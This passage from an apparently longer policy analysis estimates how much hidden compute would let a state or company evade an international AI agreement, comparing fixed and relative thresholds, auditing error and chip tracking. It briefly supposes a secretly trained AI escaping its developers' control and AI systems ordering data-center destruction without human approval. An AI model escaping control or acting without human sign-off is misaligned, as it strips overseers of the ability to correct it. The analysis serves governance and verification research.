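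If a small lead in self-improving AI can decide the outcome, the threshold is close to the least compute that could produce one. For a one-year project to train a dangerous successor, the low estimate was 8,000 to 16,000 H100e. If institutions slow everything down, an isolated effort would matter only if it had enough chips to run millions of AI workers or could stay ahead for years. The threshold for economic dominance would then be in the millions of H100e, but the one for a cyber campaign would hardly change.

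The disagreement also affects whether an agreement based on warning can work. Daley thinks two rivals might accept mutual monitoring if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the harm from the other side's emergency response would outweigh the benefits of concealment. If a large lead could be decisive, the leading state would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

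### Whether idle compute makes a collapse worse

Large declared clusters help others respond to a small hidden effort, but they also let everyone race faster if the agreement collapses. Forethought calls this restrained compute "dry tinder". It estimates that compute would grow another 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, and applies the same fivefold speedup to each tenfold increase.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
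|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 | less than a day |

Kokotajlo accepts the basic concern and gives a month as a possible figure for 2033. The result is sensitive to how strongly speed depends on compute. If speed scaled as compute to the power of 0.45, Greenblatt's weight for R&D compute, the 2033 figure would be about six and a half weeks. Speed probably depends on compute more strongly than that, because extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

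Idle compute is especially dangerous if research speed depends strongly on compute, but the same assumption makes isolated hidden efforts weak. If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, an effort with a hundredth of the compute advances at one twenty-fifth of the speed. Kokotajlo similarly argues that anyone who thinks a tiny project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies to do it in months. But this speed advantage protects the other parties only if they are free to restart their large projects before the hidden effort finishes.

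Another danger is that companies under Plan A would publish new algorithms even when regulators forbade their use. A state that broke the deal could apply all the forbidden methods at once. It would need hardly any hidden compute, because it could use its declared clusters and everyone's published research.

Other governments might not respond even if they could. Forethought imagines that the United States breaks the deal and China must decide whether to destroy American data centers. If China does, it can expect to lose its own in return, at enormous economic cost. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent a quick rebuild. If it does nothing, both countries keep their compute and race.

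Destroying the new data centers could even leave China in a worse position. Under Plan A, countries keep some compute in "cold storage", beyond the rival's reach, in proportion to what they had before the deal. Forethought says China would have 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35%, but China would have only 8% of the compute in cold storage and the United States 80%. If each side destroyed the other's new data centers, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

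Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be very costly, so that governments use it only to prevent something worse, not to settle trade disputes. Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat of destruction might fail in an ambiguous case. If a new US president believed that companies had found a safe path to superintelligence, and other governments thought the president was probably right, those governments might let the United States proceed. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would nearly eliminate the time needed to agree, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

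Forethought leans toward freezing hardware and allowing software to improve slowly. If the freeze collapsed, companies would have to build data centers before they could race at full speed. Adding hardware later would also be easier than persuading companies to destroy it. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that spare compute can make it possible to use safer designs that might be ten times less efficient.

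Hidden efforts could benefit more from the software approach because methods, unlike chips, can leak. Forethought wants to limit this benefit with better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software tailored to declared hardware. If those measures failed, the threshold for an isolated effort would fall every year. With growing hardware, that threshold would be higher. But a state that could switch its declared clusters to training might need only a small secret advantage in algorithms.

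### Whether anyone would start a hidden effort

One critic of Plan A argued in the online discussion that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement might be too frightened to cheat, and that countries that had already destroyed their chip factories would probably bomb any secret project they found. Another participant replied that each country can still gain power by building a model more capable than is best for both. If governments considered AI more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit but would still have a reason to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes honor their commitments even when they would gain by cheating.

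The reply assumes that the violator can control what it builds. A government gains nothing by secretly training a more capable model if it expects the model to escape its control, but it has a much stronger incentive to do so if it fears only its rival's AI.

In the scenario with a Chinese secret project, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that the project stays undetected and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. (The 20% estimate of overtaking also counts projects that are merely on track to overtake.) But a low chance of success is not enough to rule out an attempt, which is worthwhile for a state if

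p × gain from success > (1 − p) × loss from failure

where p is the chance of success. At a p of 10%, the gain must be more than nine times the loss. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world might easily believe that it was, especially if it thought others would respond to a failed attempt only with sanctions.

One reader objected that China would win whatever happened to its secret project, because the agreement would slow the United States. That slowdown is a reason for China to sign, but China would benefit from it without cheating. A secret project would put that benefit at risk, because if it were discovered, American companies might resume development with far more compute than China had hidden.

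The likelihood of an attempt affects how much inspectors should spend on finding small efforts and how much they should worry about one in the uncertain part of the range, but not how much compute a successful effort needs. Restart capacity more directly affects a state's decision to start a hidden project. If others can overtake a small project within weeks of discovering it, a state has little reason to begin one unless it can use the lead almost immediately or also draw on its declared chips.

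## Setting the number: fixed amount or share of the frontier

A hidden effort matters if it can reach any one of the three outcomes, so the threshold is the smallest amount of compute that is enough for at least one of them. To find that amount, whoever sets the threshold has to estimate all three outcomes for the same date and the same period. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the outcomes that the parties want to prevent.
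2. Assume the best starting position that inspectors cannot rule out.
3. Choose the time allowed, which is how long an effort might run before others discover it and remove its advantage.
4. Estimate the compute needed for each outcome, with a low and a high figure.
5. Take the smallest low figure as the threshold, and publish the range with it.

In the notation used for a single outcome, the threshold is the minimum of C*(O, T, S) over the outcomes O on the list. Taking the minimum follows the IAEA's "cannot be excluded" standard. A government that fears only one outcome can leave out the others, but it should expect a different threshold from a government that fears all three.

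### A worked example for three regimes

The example starts at the end of 2026 and allows two years, twice Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Declared compute | 40 million H100e worldwide, of which the leading developer has 5 million |
| Training | 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization |
| Starting position | A recent open-weight model and the methods of late 2026 |
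| Dangerous successor | 16,000 to 160,000 H100e-years for the whole project (the low and middle estimates) |
| Catching up under a halt | A final run of 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, doubled to allow for pilot runs and failures |
| Catching up under a slowdown | A tenth of one frontier company's compute, where that company has either 5 million H100e or a 24th of the world's stock |
| Catching up under a research cap | 20% to 100% of the leading developer's research compute, which a 15% cap limits to 750,000 H100e |
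| Lead in algorithms | Methods seven times as efficient as everyone else's |
| Research before the agreement | A leading company had 870,000 H100e for research, and methods improved threefold a year |
| Research under a halt or slowdown | The effort has ten times that company's labor, from AI models on permitted chips, and an elasticity of substitution between 1 and 0.5 |
| Declared methods | No progress under a halt, 1.2 times a year under a slowdown, threefold a year under a cap |

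A sevenfold gain would bring China level with the United States. Between companies of equal size, it equals about a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The next table gives the hardware a hidden effort must run throughout the two years, with its share of the world's declared compute in parentheses.

| Outcome | Halt | Managed slowdown | Cap on research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous successor | 8,000–80,000 (0.02–0.2%) | 8,000–80,000 (0.02–0.2%) | 8,000–80,000 (0.02–0.2%) |
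| Catching up | 24,000–80,000 (0.06–0.2%) | 170,000–500,000 (0.4–1.3%) | 150,000–750,000 (0.4–1.9%) |
| Decisive lead in algorithms | 40,000–360,000 (0.1–0.9%) | 40,000–440,000 (0.1–1.1%) | 660,000–2.3 million (1.7–5.8%) |
| Smallest | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 outside the companies, 150,000 inside them |

The first row is the same in every column because the danger of a model depends on what it can do, not on what the agreement allows others to do. Two years is also too short for the effort to gain much by waiting for better methods. The figure of 8,000 H100e falls to 4,000 if the effort trains in 8-bit arithmetic, and rises to 2 million on the high estimate of 4 million H100e-years.

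Catching up takes far less compute under a halt, because the frontier stops advancing. Under the other two regimes, the shares should hold for the whole period, but the chip counts apply only at the start. If declared compute grows 1.5 times a year, the 500,000 H100e figure rises to 1.1 million by the end of the second year.

A lead in algorithms takes the most compute under a research cap, because the effort's rivals use AI researchers too. They improve their methods ninefold in two years, so a company that wants a sevenfold lead has to improve its own 63-fold in that time, which means progressing almost 1.9 times as fast. That takes another 660,000 H100e if its AI labor grows in proportion to its research compute, and another 2.3 million if its labor stays the same and the elasticity is 1.

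The threshold for a dangerous successor is of little use against companies under a research cap. A leading developer may openly use 750,000 H100e for research, over 90 times the smallest amount in the table (8,000 H100e), so it could train such a model without hiding anything. The 8,000 H100e figure applies only to parties outside the scheme. For companies inside it, the smallest significant amount is 150,000 H100e, which a trailing company could use to catch up.

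These figures also assume that the party lacks a frontier model. Under a halt, a state that kept a copy of one has already caught up, so only the other two outcomes are relevant to it.

### Which inputs matter most

The sensitivity analysis below assumes a halt and changes one input at a time. The base case has an elasticity of 1 and a halving time of 27 months, which corresponds to a cut in research labor to 10%.

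| Change from the base case | Dangerous successor | Sevenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Public knowledge only, no capable model | 40,000 | 660,000 |
| Copy of a frontier model | 30–6,000 | 40,000 |
| Halving time of 4 months | 1,400 | 40,000 |
| Halving time of 7.6 months | 5,300 | 40,000 |
| Halving time of 76 months | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Elasticity of 2.58 | 8,000 | Almost none |
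| Elasticity of 0.5 | 8,000 | 360,000 |
| Elasticity of 0 | 8,000 | 770,000 |
| One year allowed | 16,000 | 190,000 |
| Five years allowed | 2,900 | 5,000 |
| Ten years allowed | 600 | 1,100 |

Starting weights have the largest effect on the threshold for a dangerous successor. An effort without a capable model has to do more of its own research, so the second row multiplies the final run by 10 instead of 2. An effort with frontier weights may need only post-training, and nobody knows how much. The lower figure of 30 H100e assumes 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit in MIRI's draft, and the upper figure assumes a tenth of the calculations in the low estimate. Both assume 5% utilization, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example. At that utilization, a tenth of the calculations takes almost as much hardware as the whole project in the base case.

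The hardware needed for the lead in algorithms depends most on elasticity, and can range from almost nothing to nearly what a leading company had for all its research. Starting weights matter here because the effort has no AI researchers without a capable model. If it then has only as many people as a leading company, its experiments need about 17 times as much hardware as in the base case. Having its own copy of a frontier model doesn't change the base case, which already assumes that the effort can use one, as it legally could under a halt.

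The time allowed strongly affects both outcomes. If governments could find and stop any effort within one year instead of five, they could tolerate 16,000 H100e instead of 2,900. Most of the other inputs are facts about the technology, but the parties partly control the time allowed, because they can pay for more inspections and agree on their response in advance.

The halving time seems to matter little over two years, but it matters more over longer periods. For an effort that has five years, the threshold for a dangerous successor is 3,200 H100e if the halving time is 76 months and 200 H100e if it is 7.6 months. A long halving time therefore protects most against long-running efforts.

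The choice of which model counts as dangerous accounts for most of the 250-fold range between the low and high estimates. Of the other inputs, only the starting weights matter as much. Tests of existing models could show whether the low estimate is too cautious.

### How the two definitions drift apart

An agreement can state its limit as 8,000 H100e or as 0.02% of declared compute, and the choice makes little difference on the day the agreement begins. A year later the two limits differ, because the relative limit permits more chips as declared developers buy more, while the absolute limit has to fall as algorithms improve, following the decay formula for training compute.

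If methods improve by a factor a each year and declared compute grows by a factor g, the ratio between the two thresholds after t years is

ratio(t) = ratio(0) × (a × g)^t

The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of a × g each year, so the ratio between the thresholds set by the two definitions grows by the same factor. The next table tracks the smallest effort that could train a dangerous successor in two years and an effort with a tenth of the leading developer's compute.

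| | Dangerous successor | Catching up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 60 |
| After three years of managed slowdown (methods 1.2 times a year, compute 1.5 times) | 4,600 H100e | 1.7 million H100e | 360 |
| After three years at recent rates (methods 3 times a year, compute 2.6 times) | 300 H100e | 8.8 million H100e | 30,000 |

An agreement can accidentally speed up this drift. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of improved methods that nobody has yet used. Anyone who obtained these methods could train a dangerous model with less compute, so the absolute threshold would fall during the delay while declared developers' released frontier models stayed the same.

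Growth in declared compute also makes a fixed threshold harder to check. To rule out a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e in a world with 20 million, inspectors must account for all but 0.5% of the total. In a world with 200 million, they must account for all but 0.05%. At the recent growth rate, that tenfold increase takes about two years and five months. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the threshold would also have to fall about 14-fold, to about 7,000 H100e, and inspectors would have to account for all but 0.0035% of the total.

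Current accounts are much less complete than that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder belongs to smaller companies that inspectors could presumably identify, and an agreement would require states to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is 5% of the total and ten times a limit of 100,000.

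Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China in breach of US export controls through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. These chips went to many buyers and most are probably used for ordinary commercial work, so they do not amount to one hidden project. But the range of the estimate shows that the uncertainty about how much compute one country has is larger than a fixed limit of 100,000 H100e.

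### Which definition suits which regime

A fixed amount suits a halt, where a share has no advantage and could mislead. If chips wore out and nobody replaced them, a limit of 0.02% would fall with the stock, even though a dangerous model would still need as much compute as before.

A managed slowdown needs one threshold set as a share of the frontier, for efforts that might catch up, and another set as a fixed amount, for efforts that might train a dangerous successor. Under a research cap, the natural unit for each company is a share of its own compute, but a fixed amount is still necessary for everyone else.

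A relative limit fails when a small share is enough to do harm. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* requires companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. For a developer with 5 million H100e, the permitted 5% is 250,000 H100e. With that much compute, the developer could produce a dangerous successor in a little over three weeks, according to the low estimate.

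The same problem affects the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors might fail to trace. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a state with that share would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. That may be right, but 1.5% of 40 million H100e is 600,000, which could supply the low estimate of 16,000 H100e-years in ten days. Governments could reasonably base a threshold on the decade if they fear only a rival's victory, but not if they fear a model that escapes control or helps with an attack.

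Relative limits also allow more research compute as a company's hardware grows. When a 15% cap replaces a 64% research share, the company's research compute falls by a factor of 4.3. If its hardware grows 2.6 times a year, its research compute returns to the old level in about 18 months. To keep research compute constant, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 2.6 each year, from 15% to under 6% after one year and about 2% after two.

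If the limit is a share of compute, it also matters whose compute is the denominator. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If the agreement set the limit at 1% of each country's own compute, the United States could hide an effort equal to about 9% of China's compute, nine times what China could hide. A common denominator, such as the world's declared compute, would give both countries the same limit and prevent a state from raising its own limit much by declaring more chips.

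An absolute limit is flawed because it flags efforts that have no prospect of catching up. Under a managed slowdown, a hidden effort with 10,000 H100e exceeds the smallest amount in the table, but it has only a fiftieth of what it would need to match a leading developer with 5 million H100e, and it falls further behind every year. If the model it trains is weaker than models that dozens of companies already sell, stopping the effort may do little for safety.

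The number of such cases grows if nobody revises a fixed limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some frontier models will stay below the line, so the projection may be too high. Even so, a limit that once covered only frontier models will come to cover many ordinary ones. Lowering the limit as algorithms improve adds more.

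Koopmanschap and Barten add a practical objection to a falling limit, which is that enforcement measures stop working as the threshold shrinks. They call the level at which a measure fails its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect searches for undeclared facilities to reach it before the tracking of new chips does. Similarly, in Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, dangerous training might eventually fit on academic hardware, which would make agreements between parties who distrust each other impossible. An absolute threshold will therefore work only for a limited time unless the agreement also slows research.

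### Combining a fixed amount with a share

The obvious combined rule is to treat an effort as significant when it exceeds either limit:

threshold(t) = the smaller of A × 2^(−t/h) and s × D(t)

Here A is the initial fixed amount, h is the halving time, s is the permitted share and D(t) is declared compute. With the figures in the worked example, the share has no effect. The fixed amount starts at 8,000 H100e and falls over time, while a 0.4% share starts at 160,000 H100e and grows. The share would matter only if the parties rejected the low estimate. If they adopted the high estimate of 2 million H100e, a hidden effort would reach the 0.4% share long before the fixed amount.

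Attaching a different response to each limit makes more sense. Above the fixed amount, the other parties would demand an inspection and close the project down. Above the share, they would also prepare to resume their own development, because the effort could then catch up or overtake them. At the start of a managed slowdown, the fixed amount would be 8,000 H100e and the share would be about 170,000 H100e, the smallest amount for catching up. An effort between the two limits might build a dangerous model but could not win a race, so resuming development would not help against it.

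A state that could later switch its declared chips to training might gain a sevenfold algorithmic lead with 40,000 H100e of hidden experiments. For states with large declared stocks, the upper level should therefore be nearer 40,000 than 170,000 H100e (40,000 is about 0.1% of declared compute). The higher figure could still apply to an isolated group. Under a halt, there is little room for two levels, since catching up takes only 24,000 H100e.

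A cap on research compute could be combined with a limit on which models do the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a compute cap with a lag, under which companies may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old for AI research. They think a cap is about as good as a lag or slightly better, and that using both would be best if politics allowed it. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has more effect later. In the sensitivity table's terms, a cap limits experiment compute and a lag limits AI labor. If labor and compute are poor substitutes for each other, a company that evaded only one of the limits would gain much less.

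Capability tests could also correct a share that had become too generous. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments measure the capability of companies' internal models and adjust the required shares to match. It argues that a constant percentage produces most of its delay at fairly low capability levels, although delay is more valuable later, when progress is riskier and AI can do more safety work. Adjusting the share by capability restores part of what an absolute threshold provides, but it works only for models that inspectors can test, so for a hidden effort a fixed amount of compute remains the only substitute for testing.

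### Limiting accumulated compute

A limit on hardware can miss a small project that takes many years. With present methods, a project with 1,000 H100e would need 16 years to do the 16,000 H100e-years of work in the low estimate. If the compute required halves every 27 months and the project waits for the best moment to start training, it would finish in about eight and a half years, including the wait. A hardware limit that starts at 8,000 H100e and falls at the same rate would take six years and nine months to reach 1,000.

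The project would exceed a limit on accumulated H100e-years sooner. If the limit starts at 16,000 H100e-years and falls at the same rate, the project crosses it after about four years and three months, having done about 4,300 H100e-years of work. That leaves four years before the project could finish, instead of less than two.

A large project would breach the cumulative limit later than it would breach a limit on hardware. A project with 100,000 H100e needs two months to accumulate 16,000 H100e-years, and by then it may have already trained its model. An agreement that used a cumulative limit would therefore still need a limit on hardware.

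If chips last about five years, 3,200 H100e can supply a total of about 16,000 H100e-years of compute, which is what the low-estimate project needs with today's methods. A smaller hidden stock could not finish that project unless someone replaced its chips. Inspectors therefore have reason to care about the supply of new chips even when the existing hidden stock looks too small to matter.

Accumulated compute is a poor measure of an algorithmic lead because the compute needed for a given lead depends on how long the project runs. The sensitivity table implies that a sevenfold lead takes 190,000 H100e-years of experiments in a one-year project, 80,000 in a two-year project and 11,000 in a ten-year project. With an elasticity of 1, a slower project has more labor for each experiment and needs fewer experiments in total. A limit on accumulated compute chosen for a short project would therefore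 be far too high for a long one.

A cumulative limit also requires rules about what to count. A university that ran 500 H100e for ten years would accumulate 5,000 H100e-years without training anything dangerous, so the total should include only compute that its owner has not declared or cannot explain. All sites that one party controls should share a single total. It is harder to decide whether old work should eventually stop counting, because an unfinished training run loses its value as methods improve, but a discovery made five years ago may still be useful.

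### Comparing the thresholds with a 6% auditing error

Larsen and Dean consider a 6% auditing error achievable, which gives a sense of how precise a relative limit could be. That 6% is a share of one company's compute, while the worked example uses shares of the world's compute, so comparing them requires a common unit.

| Quantity | H100e | Share of the leading developer's compute | Share of world compute |
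|---|---|---|---|
| 6% error at the leading developer | 300,000 | 6% | 0.75% |
| Smallest effort for a dangerous successor | 8,000 | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| Smallest effort for catching up under a research cap | 150,000 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Smallest effort for a decisive lead under a research cap | 660,000 | 13% | 1.7% |

An error of 300,000 H100e is nearly 40 times the smallest effort that could train a dangerous successor. Auditing with an error this large could not enforce a halt by itself, which is one reason to confine chips to monitored facilities or switch them off. The same error is twice what a trailing company of equal size would need to catch up under a cap, but less than half of what a company would need for a decisive lead.

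The comparison assumes that the 6% error applies to all of the company's compute. If it applies only to the research figure, it is 6% of 750,000, or 45,000 H100e. That is small enough for both company thresholds but still more than five times too large for the successor.

Either version covers only compute that auditors can see. Lifland distinguishes verifying that visible compute follows the claimed allocation from verifying that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. Even perfect company disclosures wouldn't reveal the size of an undeclared data center. The 6% and the 1.5% of untraced chips therefore aren't parts of one total and can't be added together, and no one should expect reducing one to reduce the other.

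Idle chips also add uncertainty about the visible compute. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, 7% of the company's compute is idle, counting spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. That is more than the whole auditing error, so the 6% is achievable only if auditors can confirm that these chips are idle.

Under a 15% cap, a company that used the full 6% margin for research would have 21%, or 1.4 times its permitted research compute. With the same labor and an elasticity of 1, its research would go about 16% faster than that of an equally large rival that obeyed the cap, or 40% faster if its AI labor grew in proportion to its compute. Over two years, with rivals improving threefold a year, the cheating company's methods would become 1.4 to 2.4 times as efficient as theirs, a lead of two to five months at the frontier's recent pace. The same margin would matter more under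 a tighter cap. With a 5% cap, an undetected 6% would more than double the company's research compute.
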